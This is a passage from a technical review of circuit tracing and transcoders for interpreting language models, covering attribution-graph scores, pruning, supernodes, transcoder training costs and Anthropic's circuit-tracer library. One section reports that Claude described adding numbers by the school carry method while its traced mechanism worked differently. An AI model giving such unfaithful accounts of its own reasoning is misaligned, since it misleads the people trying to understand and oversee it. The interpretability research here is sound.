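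Taking absolute values has two drawbacks. First, negative edges count as influence. The error edge of −1 into "say Austin" worked against the answer, but it counts the same as an edge of +1. Second, large edges that cancel out can hide a smaller one that matters. If a feature receives +100, −99 and +1, the last edge supplies half of the net input of 2 but gets a share of only 0.5%. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, which would fix the first problem but would also remove every inhibitory effect from the calculation. Influence is best used to rank nodes, and the signed edges are still needed to tell whether a node helped or hurt.

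### Two scores for what the errors leave out

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. Every path traced back from the output ends at a token or an error node, so their influences sum to 1. In the example, the error nodes have a total influence of 0.23 and the two tokens have 0.45 and 0.32, so the replacement score is $0.45 + 0.32 = 0.77$.

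The completeness score looks at each node's immediate inputs. It takes the share that doesn't come from errors and averages it over the nodes, weighted by their influence on the output. The output node itself counts at its probability, taken here as 1:

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.8 + 0.6} = \frac{2.17}{2.4} \approx 0.90$$

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both scores in nearly the same words. It describes replacement as the fraction of paths from token to output that run entirely through features. The example has three such paths, with strengths of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.32, which again add up to 0.77.

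Replacement counts only explanations that go all the way back to the prompt, whereas completeness also gives partial credit to those that go part of the way. The gap between the two scores widens as paths get longer. Suppose every node in a single chain gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from error. Completeness is then 0.8 however long the chain is, but replacement is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, so it drops to 0.51 after three steps and 0.33 after five. This is one reason to want transcoders that give short paths. In one of Anthropic's graphs, for a sentence about reaching patent examiners by telephone, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61.

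Both scores differ from reconstruction error, because an error vector matters to a graph only if later features read from it. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* compares three kinds of sparse autoencoder on 300 conversations. The one with the highest scores on both measures had a slightly higher normalised reconstruction error on individual tokens than one of the others (0.167 against 0.162). Both scores also apply to the local replacement model, so they would still be high if the features imitated the MLPs well by a different mechanism.

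### Pruning

Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues first rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of its target's input by the target's influence, and keep the top edges that together account for 98% of the total score. An edge that supplies most of the input to an unimportant feature therefore scores low. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges.

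The researchers measure what pruning loses by recomputing both scores with the pruned nodes counted as errors. Removing "capital" from the example would lower replacement from 0.77 to 0.45 and completeness from 0.90 to 0.77. The graph would also lose the word that specifies what kind of answer the model should give.

This could happen, depending on how one reads the rule. The total influence in the example is 2.4, and "say Austin", "Texas" and "Dallas" account for 77% of it. Adding "capital" brings the figure to 90%. Anthropic's published pseudocode keeps nodes only while the running total is at or below the threshold, so it would drop "capital" at an 80% threshold. Hanna and Ameisen describe the rule as keeping the fewest nodes that reach the threshold, which would retain it. The two versions differ by about one node even in a graph with thousands, so the difference matters mostly in toy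 examples.

The choice of threshold makes a larger difference. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of an invented "International Advanced Security Group":

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. Although later cuts lose more completeness per node, the table shows no clear reason to stop at 0.8. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand, to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

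Hanna and Ameisen have since used the same thresholds, 80% and 98%, for the Qwen-3 models. *DifFRACT* also uses them for image generators, but first merges nodes for the same feature at different positions. This shrinks a typical graph from about 10,000 nodes to 900–1,000. It also exempts error nodes from pruning, so the reader can still see what the graph fails to explain.

### Labels and supernodes

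A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Anthropic built an interface for reading these graphs. A researcher can click on a node to see its strongest connections and the text that activates its feature, follow a path, and pin the nodes that seem important.

Features in the early and late layers are the easiest to label. Early features often respond to a specific word, and late features often promote one, as with the feature labeled "say Austin". Features in the middle layers are more abstract, so the researchers also looked at how these features connect to others when labeling them. They sometimes started from automatically generated labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

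Many features in a graph play nearly the same role. In the trace of the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers merge them into one supernode. They look for features that promote each other and affect later nodes in the same direction, but the grouping depends on the claim they want to illustrate.

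These near-duplicates arise partly because transcoders tend to learn features narrower than the concept a person has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features seemed to be even narrower in larger transcoders, so building a bigger one won't remove the need for grouping.

The researchers compute the edge between two supernodes by averaging the edges between their members, giving more weight to target features that get most of their input from outside their own supernode. Suppose the target supernode has two features. The first gets 90% of its input from outside the supernode, while the second gets only 10% because the first mostly drives it. If an earlier node supplies 0.6 of the first feature's input and 0.05 of the second's, a plain average gives 0.33 and the weighted average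 gives about 0.55. The weighted average better reflects how much the earlier node drives the supernode as a whole.

Supernodes are the most subjective part of a trace. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before running intervention tests, which prevented them from adjusting the groups to fit the results. But Ameisen and colleagues don't measure how coherent the groups are and leave readers to judge. They also don't compute completeness for the final diagrams, which deliberately omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as one that recognises a maths problem. A completeness of 0.70 shown next to a diagram with eight boxes therefore doesn't measure how much the boxes explain.

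Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, by their decoder vectors or their edges, but none of the methods could produce all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) later proposed a way to form supernodes with less human labour, and *ADAG* (2026) clusters the units in a graph and writes a description of each cluster.

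### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Feature labels are usually guesses based on examples, but for addition one can check every case. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it correctly completed with 95. For each feature active on the "=" sign, they then plotted how active it was on all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99. A diagonal stripe means the feature responds to a particular sum, and a regular grid means it responds to particular final digits.

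The graph has several paths that run in parallel:

- The magnitude path works with rough sizes. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to one for sums near 92.
- The last-digit path ignores size. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to one for sums that end in 5.
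- A third path, of moderate precision, carries more exact information about the numbers themselves.

The paths meet in features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer. Neither of the first two paths would be enough alone, but together they identify 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

The features in the middle of these paths, which combine a property of one number with a property of the other, are called lookup table features. They work like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs them. A feature that reads directly from the two numbers has an input of the form $h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b)$, plus a constant that one can ignore here, and therefore

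$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

Suppose this feature is active on 1+4 and 2+3, as a "the sum is 5" feature should be. Both terms on the left are then above the threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature would therefore also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, whose sums are 4 and 6. A lookup feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 doesn't have this problem, because swapping the second numbers of two such pairs still gives pairs ending in 6 and 9. A later feature can then combine the pairs whose sums end in the same digit, such as 6+9 and 7+8.

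The trace broadly agrees with earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who studied neurons and described addition in language models as a "bag of heuristics". It also shows how the heuristics connect. The smaller 18-layer model has similar but less precise families of features. It gets 98.6% of the problems right, compared with 100% for Haiku.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. That is the method taught in school, but the graph for the original answer in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add. This one example shows why a researcher might want a trace as well as the model's own explanation, though it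 can't show how often such explanations are wrong.

The model also uses the lookup feature for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems. The feature is active in academic citations, for example when the model has to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began around 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. Someone who saw only the prompt "36+59" would probably have given the feature too narrow a label.

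Before they made the plots, the researchers labeled features from ordinary text. They mislabeled a lookup feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, because of what tended to come next in the passages. They expect such mistakes to be worse for subjects like refusing harmful requests, where many features differ only slightly and there is no table of 10,000 cases to check against.

### What Anthropic took from the 2024 papers

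Ameisen and colleagues write that the core logic for building their graphs is "essentially the same" as in the paper by Dunefsky and colleagues, but extended to cross-layer transcoders. They call that paper and the one by Ge and colleagues the most similar work to their own, since both use transcoders and frozen nonlinearities to draw a graph for a single prompt. They list four differences: cross-layer features that absorb redundant ones, a more global way of pruning, error nodes, and a more powerful interface.

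The cross-layer features are the largest change to the mathematics, though an edge is still an activation times a weight. Pruning also changes substantially. The greedy search in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* discards weak paths at each step, whereas the matrix $B$ adds up all the paths before any pruning. In the Austin example, a search that kept only the strongest contributor at each step would go from the output to "say Austin", then to "Texas", then to "Dallas", and would never find "capital".

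Anthropic has a weaker claim to error nodes. The appendix to the 2024 paper already includes them as an option and credits the approach to Samuel Marks and colleagues, who had used it with sparse autoencoders. The same appendix derives the rule that a node's incoming edges sum to its total, but assumes that the transcoders make no errors. Anthropic's contribution was to include the errors in the model itself, so that the rule holds exactly on every prompt, and to build the two scores on them.

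Freezing attention was an even older technique. Dunefsky and colleagues call it standard practice and trace it to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues that Ameisen and colleagues also cite for this step. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, co-wrote both that paper and *Circuit Tracing*.

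## Choosing and training the replacement: neurons, per-layer or cross-layer transcoders

The choice of units to replace the MLPs affects how long a graph's paths are, how much influence comes from errors, and how much computing power is needed before the first trace. There are three main options. The model's own neurons need no training. Per-layer transcoders, as in the 2024 papers, each imitate one MLP. Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic chose, take the most computing power to train and usually give the shortest paths.

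### Where the cross-layer design came from

The October 2024 note on crosscoders by Lindsey and colleagues starts from a problem with training a separate autoencoder on each layer. A feature that the model computes once can stay in the residual stream for many layers, and each layer's autoencoder then learns its own copy. In their hypothetical example, a model combines two features to make a third. A single set of features for all layers would need only these three, while separate autoencoders would find 13, with many arrows that only connect a feature to its own copy in the next layer.

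They also suspected that models spread single steps of computation over several MLPs. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, two neighbouring layers can act almost like one wider layer. Each layer's output would then contain only part of a feature that the two layers build together. They called this cross-layer superposition.

A crosscoder handles both cases by computing its features from several layers at once and using them to reconstruct all of those layers. With $a^\ell$ for the activations at layer $\ell$, the basic form is

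$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_E^\ell\, a^\ell + b_E\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^\ell = W_D^\ell f + b_D^\ell$$

Each feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer, so its direction can change from layer to layer. In an 18-layer model, most features' directions changed substantially, though much less than chance would predict.

This basic form is awkward for tracing causes, because a feature that helps reconstruct one layer can depend on later layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also tried features that read from one layer and write only to that layer and later ones. A cross-layer transcoder uses such features to predict MLP outputs from the residual stream. The note mentions only preliminary experiments with it.

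In early results, crosscoders reached a lower loss than per-layer autoencoders with the same total number of features, but in large training runs they needed about twice as much computing power to reach the same loss. That loss includes a measure of how sparsely the features describe each layer separately. When the researchers instead counted active features over the whole model, crosscoders had a large advantage, because a feature that persists across layers counts once instead of once per layer. The whole-model count is more relevant to circuit tracing, since a graph includes every layer.

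Lindsey and colleagues hoped to save computation by limiting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss changed roughly in proportion to the window's width, so no width gave an especially good trade-off between computation and loss. *fmxcoders* later raised the concern that only one or two layers effectively drive the average crosscoder feature, even though its decoders spread over all of them. This concern doesn't directly apply to cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer by design.

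### How a cross-layer transcoder works

In the version that Ameisen and colleagues trained, the features at layer $\ell$ have activations

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_E^\ell\, x^\ell)$$

where $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at that layer. The reconstruction of the layer's MLP output adds up contributions from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_D^{k \to \ell}\, a^k$$

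A per-layer transcoder keeps only the term with $k = \ell$. Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert d_i^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

Here $y^\ell$ is the true MLP output, $d_i^\ell$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants the researchers choose.

The first term penalises errors at every layer. The second penalises active features. In the 2024 transcoders, this penalty doubled whenever a feature's activation doubled, which encouraged the network to understate strong features. The new penalty uses the tanh function, which rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1. Raising its input from 3 to 6 raises its output by only 0.005, so the penalty is close to a count of the clearly active features. The input includes the decoder's length because the network could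 otherwise lower the penalty by halving a feature's activation and doubling its decoder.

Joining the decoders end to end also keeps the penalty low for features that write to many layers. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of 16 layers has a joint length of 4, whereas the crosscoder experiments added the lengths, which would give 16. Jakob Hansen, who trained cross-layer transcoders for the open Qwen 3 models, also tried adding the lengths. This made little difference to how unevenly the active features were spread over the layers, and it made $c$ harder to set.

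### What the extra decoders cost

Most of a cross-layer transcoder's parameters are in its decoders. Take Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers and a residual stream of width 2,304, and suppose a transcoder has 2.5 million features spread evenly over the layers. A feature in the first layer has 26 decoder vectors and one in the last layer has a single vector, for an average of 13.5. The number of decoder parameters is therefore

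$$2{,}500{,}000 \times 13.5 \times 2{,}304 \approx 78 \text{ billion}$$

Per-layer transcoders with the same number of features need about 6 billion decoder parameters. Both designs have another 6 billion in their encoders, so the cross-layer version has about 84 billion parameters in total, roughly 32 times as many as Gemma.

Training a transcoder takes more memory than storing it. Stepan Shabalin, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues, who wrote the part of the joint report on training transcoders, found that they could store parameters in 16 bits but had to keep the optimiser's running averages in 32. With two averages for each parameter, training takes ten bytes per parameter. The cross-layer transcoder would need about 835 gigabytes, more than ten 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 chips can hold. The per-layer set would need about 115 gigabytes, or less than 5 if trained one layer at a time, which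 isn't possible for the cross-layer transcoder because its layers have to be trained together.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a training run with 2 million features and a billion tokens of text takes 210 H100-hours for Gemma 2 2B. They estimate that a run with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens takes 3,844 H100-hours for Gemma 2 9B, 18 times as many. More features and more text account for a factor of 7.5, and the model's greater width and depth account for the rest. Both estimates assume that the chips reach half of their theoretical speed.

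### What Anthropic got for the money

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders in several sizes for two models. These are the largest:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Reconstruction error | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | about 3 billion | 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | about 16 billion | 21.7% | 235 |

The error is relative to the size of the MLP outputs, and L0 is the average number of features active per token. Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features as the small model's and more than twice as many active per token, yet its error was nearly twice as large. The best-known graphs, which are Haiku's, therefore come from a less accurate replacement than the small model's graphs do.

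For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues also trained per-layer transcoders with 10 million features. They measured interpretability with two tests in which Claude matched features with text. In one, they gave Claude example passages for each of two features and asked which feature a new passage activated. In the other, they gave it two similar prompts and asked it to guess which one had activated a given feature. The cross-layer transcoders did better on both tests and on the trade-off between sparsity and error.

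The difference in the graphs was larger. In a pair of example graphs for an analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with per-layer ones. In another pair, for the sentence about reaching patent examiners by telephone, the scores were as follows:

| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
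| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These examples are illustrations, but averages over the researchers' test prompts support the same conclusion. The nearly equal completeness scores suggest that per-layer features explain each single step about as well as cross-layer features do. The replacement score falls with every extra step. If each graph were a simple chain, paths of 2.2 and 4.0 steps would produce exactly these scores. Those lengths are close to the ones in the other example, so most of the gap in replacement scores probably comes from shorter paths rather than better features.

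Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths mainly because models amplify information. In many models the residual stream grows through the layers, so a feature written early has to be strengthened repeatedly or later additions will outweigh it. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a seven-step path made up only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaces this path with layer 1 features that write to all later layers. A missing feature is also less likely to break the shorter path.

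However, the short path can omit steps that the model actually takes. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then strengthen each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. If the original model works that way, the simpler graph misrepresents the mechanism, a risk that Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

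Comparing the designs at the same number of features also favours the cross-layer transcoder, which has about five times as many parameters here. Ameisen and colleagues write that with equal training compute it is better on some measures and comparable on others, because it needs far fewer features to reach the same performance. This advantage is smaller than the example graphs suggest.

### Whether others found the same

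Shabalin and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. Cross-layer transcoders generally gave higher replacement scores at a given sparsity, even when both designs had the same number of parameters. But the researchers say per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse.

The two designs performed even more similarly on images. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) compares them in ViT-B/32, a model that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The model classified images about equally well with either kind in place of its MLPs, and did badly with both when they replaced the MLPs in every layer at every position. The comparison covered the model's answers but not graphs, so it doesn't contradict the finding about path length.

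Shabalin and colleagues also compared activation functions. JumpReLU did best for cross-layer transcoders but needed careful tuning, since the penalty's two constants and the learning rate affect one another. Bad settings left many features dead, meaning that they never became active. TopK, which keeps the $K$ most active features and sets the others to zero, did nearly as well and let the researchers choose the sparsity directly, though it can also leave many features dead. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* used plain ReLU for simplicity in its GPT-2 replication, with 49,152 features in each of the 12 layers. The activation function probably matters less than the choice between per-layer and cross-layer features.

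### Attempts to get the benefit more cheaply

Ameisen and colleagues suggested that most of the benefit might come from linear maps between layers that all features share, in which case features wouldn't need separate decoders for every later layer. EleutherAI researchers had already introduced something close to this in January 2025. Their skip transcoder adds a linear shortcut around the sparse features:

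$$T(x) = W_D f(x) + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b_D$$

Suppose a feature in layer 5 writes the vector $d$ to the residual stream. If layer 6 has a skip transcoder, its skip connection maps $d$ to $W_{\text{skip}}\, d$ and adds the result to the reconstruction of the layer-6 MLP. This gives the layer-5 feature something like a second decoder, and the only extra parameters are those in $W_{\text{skip}}$, which all features share.

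When Shabalin and colleagues tested the shortcut, it lowered the reconstruction error, but on GPT-2 it improved replacement scores only when very few features were active. They suspect that the shortcut passes on errors from earlier layers along with the features. Either can lower the reconstruction error, but the replacement score counts only what came from features. On Llama the shortcut seemed to help somewhat, though less than cross-layer transcoders did. Reconstruction error can therefore mislead someone choosing a transcoder for circuit tracing, especially when they are comparing different designs.

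They also tried incremental transcoders, which save parameters in another way. Each feature has one encoder and one decoder in every layer. Its activation at a layer is the sum of what its encoders have detected so far, so the decoder at layer 8 handles everything detected in layers 1 to 8. An incremental transcoder needs no more computation than a per-layer one with the same total number of features. On their own, incremental transcoders did about as well as per-layer ones with the same number of parameters. Adding a skip connection made them about as good as cross-layer transcoders, but the researchers were still investigating this result when they published it.

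In another variant, each feature used the same decoder vector at every layer it wrote to. This worked only after the researchers added adjustable offsets and scaling factors for each layer, and even then it did no better than the incremental version. This may be because a feature's direction can change between layers, as Lindsey and colleagues saw in crosscoders, and a single vector can't represent that change.

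### Training for the output, or for the graph

The losses described so far compare MLP outputs layer by layer. End-to-end training instead trains the substitute model as a whole to match the original's predictions. Shabalin and colleagues tried this on already trained skip transcoders for GPT-2, combining the two objectives. The gap between the two models' predictions, measured as KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The share of variance that the transcoders missed barely changed, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

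The drop is small, and the researchers think a different weighting might have avoided it. Still, the substitute became much better at matching the original's predictions while its graphs became slightly worse, so a high rate of matching predictions is weak evidence that a transcoder is good for tracing.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) compared transcoders with Goodfire's parameter decomposition, which splits a model's weight matrices into simple pieces. The comparison replaced all four MLPs at once in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. At first, parameter decomposition predicted text better than either kind of transcoder at equal sparsity, under three ways of counting active units. But it had been trained end to end, while the transcoders had been trained layer by layer. Its general lead disappeared when the training objectives were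 matched, though it was less sensitive to the change of objective than the transcoders, which did well mainly on the objective they were trained for.

Bushnaq and colleagues' interpretability test is also evidence against end-to-end training. A language model saw several passages that activate a feature, plus one that doesn't, and had to pick out the one that doesn't. Transcoders trained layer by layer scored about as well as the pieces from the parameter decomposition, after the researchers filtered out weakly important ones, and transcoders trained end to end scored lower.

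The parameter decomposition still had one advantage, which was that it used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces however many it was allowed. When the researchers gave transcoders a larger dictionary, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion, and further checks suggested that many of the new features were narrower versions of existing ones. This supports the concern that larger transcoders will keep splitting features, though the evidence comes from a very small model.

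Transcoders can also be trained directly for simple graphs. The forum post *Sparsely Connected Cross Layer Transcoders* describes a design in which each feature can depend on only a limited set of earlier features. Training selects this set, which is the same for every input. In Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, many of the features and connections looked interpretable. But many features died, errors stayed high, and typical features in the run shown in detail still had around a hundred connections. The post concludes that the results are too ambiguous to judge the approach.

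A simpler way to get small graphs is to train transcoders with more active features than needed and then prune the graphs. Shabalin and colleagues trained transcoders at different sparsities, pruned the graphs by different amounts, and compared graphs of the same final size. The best ones came from transcoders with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graphs. To get 20 features per token in a graph, for example, one would train for an L0 of 100 to 200 and prune the rest. This probably works better because training sets a level of sparsity to suit all text, while pruning can keep the features that matter for one output.

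### Training one outside Anthropic

Transcoders are trained on the vectors that enter and leave each MLP, and these take a lot of space to store. In Llama 3.2 1B, each token produces two vectors of 2,048 numbers in each of 16 layers. At two bytes per number, that is 131 kilobytes per token, or about 130 terabytes for a billion tokens.

Storing the vectors lets researchers shuffle them, so that each training batch mixes tokens from many documents. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling gave significantly worse results. Shabalin and colleagues found that skipping the shuffle made training less stable but hardly affected the final result. They suggest that shuffling matters less when batches are large, because a large batch is already varied. Both findings are brief remarks about different models and training code, so it's hard to tell which holds in general. An easy precaution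 is to keep a buffer of a million or more tokens, draw from it at random and refill it as it empties.

EleutherAI's clt-training library doesn't store the language model's vectors. It runs the model during training and uses each layer's vectors as they are produced, which rules out shuffling but makes end-to-end training easy to add. The library also reduces traffic between chips by sending only the few active features and having each chip reconstruct part of the output. In the usual approach, each chip handles a share of the features, and the chips then have to add up their partial reconstructions, which are long lists of numbers. In a test on four Nvidia A40s, switching to EleutherAI's method raised the chips' speed from 40% to 48% of their theoretical maximum.

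CLT-Forge, the library that Draye and colleagues released in March 2026, can also run the language model during training, but they recommend storing the vectors in compressed form. For 300 million tokens from Llama 3.2 1B, they report that compression reduces storage from about 20 terabytes to around 4. It rounds each number to 8 bits, which introduces an error of 12.5%, about as large as the whole reconstruction error of Anthropic's best transcoder for the 18-layer model. The two figures may not be directly comparable, but a group that wants very accurate transcoders should check how much the rounding affects accuracy.

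CLT-Forge also reduces computation by looking up only the active features' decoders once few enough features are active. Otherwise, when features write to many layers, decoding takes most of the compute, and most of that is multiplication by zero. With 32 times as many features per layer as the residual stream has dimensions, the lookup becomes faster at around 100 active features per token. The library's Llama transcoder reached that level a third of the way through training.

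That transcoder has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s. Shabalin and colleagues had already reported results for cross-layer transcoders on the same model, but Draye and colleagues believe theirs is the first open code to train them for a model of this size. Across GPT-2 and Llama, their transcoders explained 70 to 80% of the variance, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95. They tried training directly for the replacement score, but the results were unstable.

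The 17 hours give a rough check on Anthropic's estimates, which correspond to about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token at half the chips' theoretical speed. By the same rule, the Llama run should have taken about 20 H100-hours, but it took nearly seven times that. Outside groups will probably need several times as much compute as Anthropic estimates unless they optimise their code heavily.

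### Doing without a transcoder

One option is to use the model's own neurons, which need no training and leave no reconstruction errors. Neurons are often interpretable when strongly active but not when weakly active, so Ameisen and colleagues set neurons with activations below a threshold to zero, trying a range of thresholds. At the threshold where the remaining neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features, the model lost much more performance than it did with transcoders. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons on every measure the researchers used.

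Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They work at Transluce, an AI research organisation, and at Stanford. Their main test asks whether Llama 3.1 8B picks the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They ranked the neurons by their effect on this choice, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average activity. They then measured how much of the model's preference survived. With $m$ for the difference between the scores of the right and wrong verb, this is

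$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}$$

If the full model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, and that gap is 3.8 with only the kept neurons and 0 with none, the faithfulness is 0.95.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, roughly the same as the number of sparse autoencoder features needed. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons. Those comparisons had used the individual numbers in the MLP's output, which mix many neurons together, and circuits made from those were about 100 times larger. They had also ranked units with a noisier method than the new one, RelP. RelP freezes the neurons' nonlinearities as well as attention and normalisation, and needs only one backward pass.

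The two results don't conflict, because the tests measure different things. Anthropic's test checks whether a few active neurons per token can replace everything the MLPs do on ordinary text. The Transluce test measures how many neurons carry one distinction. All the other neurons keep their average values, which largely preserves whatever the test sentences have in common, so the 200 neurons only have to supply the difference between singular and plural. The Transluce test also compares neurons with autoencoders, so it doesn't show that neurons are as good as transcoders.

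Neurons can still be useful beyond grammar. Arora and colleagues also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas in a version of Llama 3.1 8B. They found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them. But someone has to label the neurons, and the same neuron may mean something else on another prompt.

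### What each budget allows

Researchers with no budget for training can use either neurons or transcoders that others have released. Neurons make the most sense for a narrow behaviour with a clear contrast, such as one verb form against another, or for a model that has no transcoders yet. Released transcoders are the better starting point for open-ended questions about a model that has them, because their features are easier to label than neurons.

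With one or two GPUs, per-layer transcoders are the practical choice. By the same rule as before, a set with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B should take about 30 H100-hours, compared with 210 for the cross-layer version, and it can be trained one layer at a time. TopK also reduces the number of tuning runs. The drawbacks of per-layer transcoders are longer paths, lower replacement scores and more repeated features to group by hand. However, their features keep step-by-step exchanges visible, like the one between Copenhagen and Denmark.

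A group with eight H100s can train a cross-layer transcoder for a model with about a billion parameters in a day or so, as Draye and colleagues did. The extra compute is worthwhile if the group plans to trace the same model many times, since it trains the transcoder once and gets shorter graphs every time. For Gemma 2 9B, the transcoder in Anthropic's estimate would have about 400 billion parameters. Just holding it in memory during training would take around 50 H100s, which puts it beyond the reach of most university groups.

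## Tracing a prompt in an open model with the released library

Groups that can't afford to train a transcoder can use one someone else has trained. The circuit-tracer library, which Anthropic announced on 29 May 2025, combines such a transcoder with an open model. It computes and prunes the graph, displays it for labeling, and lets the user test it by changing features.

### What Anthropic released

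Hanna and Piotrowski wrote the library as Anthropic Fellows, and Decode Research built the interface on Neuronpedia. Johnny Lin led the site and Curt Tigges led the science. Anthropic also published a notebook of examples for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, including some graphs that it hadn't yet analysed, as a starting point for others.

Anthropic didn't release weights or transcoders for any Claude model. Its announcement covers only models with public weights, and Hanna and colleagues list no Claude transcoders with the library. Lin (2025) explains in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that Neuronpedia displays the Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs from Anthropic's paper. Readers can click through these graphs, but they can't trace a new prompt in Claude or rerun it with a feature changed. Outside researchers can test the method on open models but can't check what Anthropic found in Claude.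 Lindsey and colleagues say in the joint report that the behaviours and mechanisms studied in small open models have often been less exciting than those in Haiku.

The library's first version worked only with per-layer transcoders, although Anthropic's papers had used cross-layer ones. Version 0.2.0 added support for cross-layer transcoders on 5 August 2025, according to Decode Research's *Releases*.

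### Loading a model

The easiest way to make a graph is on Neuronpedia, which needs no installation and returns one within seconds. Google Colab, a service that runs notebooks on Google's computers, also works for Gemma 2 2B, since Colab's free GPUs have 15 gigabytes of memory. Researchers with their own hardware can install the library. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 gigabytes for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 for larger models. They have tested models of up to 14 billion parameters. As of November 2025, the library was designed for a model on a single GPU and didn't support other accelerators, such as Apple's.

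To load a model, the user gives the names of the language model and its transcoders. The transcoders are often much larger than the model. By the calculation in the previous section, a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features for Gemma 2 2B has about 78 billion decoder parameters, which take up 156 gigabytes at two bytes each. The library therefore leaves the decoders on disk and loads only the vectors of features that are active on the prompt, so a GPU that is far too small to train a transcoder can still trace with one. If 100 features are active on each of ten tokens, and each feature has 13.5 decoder vectors on average, those vectors take up about 62 megabytes.

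By default, the library runs models through TransformerLens, an interpretability package that supports only the architectures people have added to it. Since version 0.3.0 (January 2026), users can choose NNsight instead, which works with most language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. NNsight is slower and uses more memory, and a new architecture needs a short file that specifies where its MLPs and other parts are. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) announced that the library could now make graphs for any model, but the model still needs transcoders, which most models don't have.

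### Computing the graph

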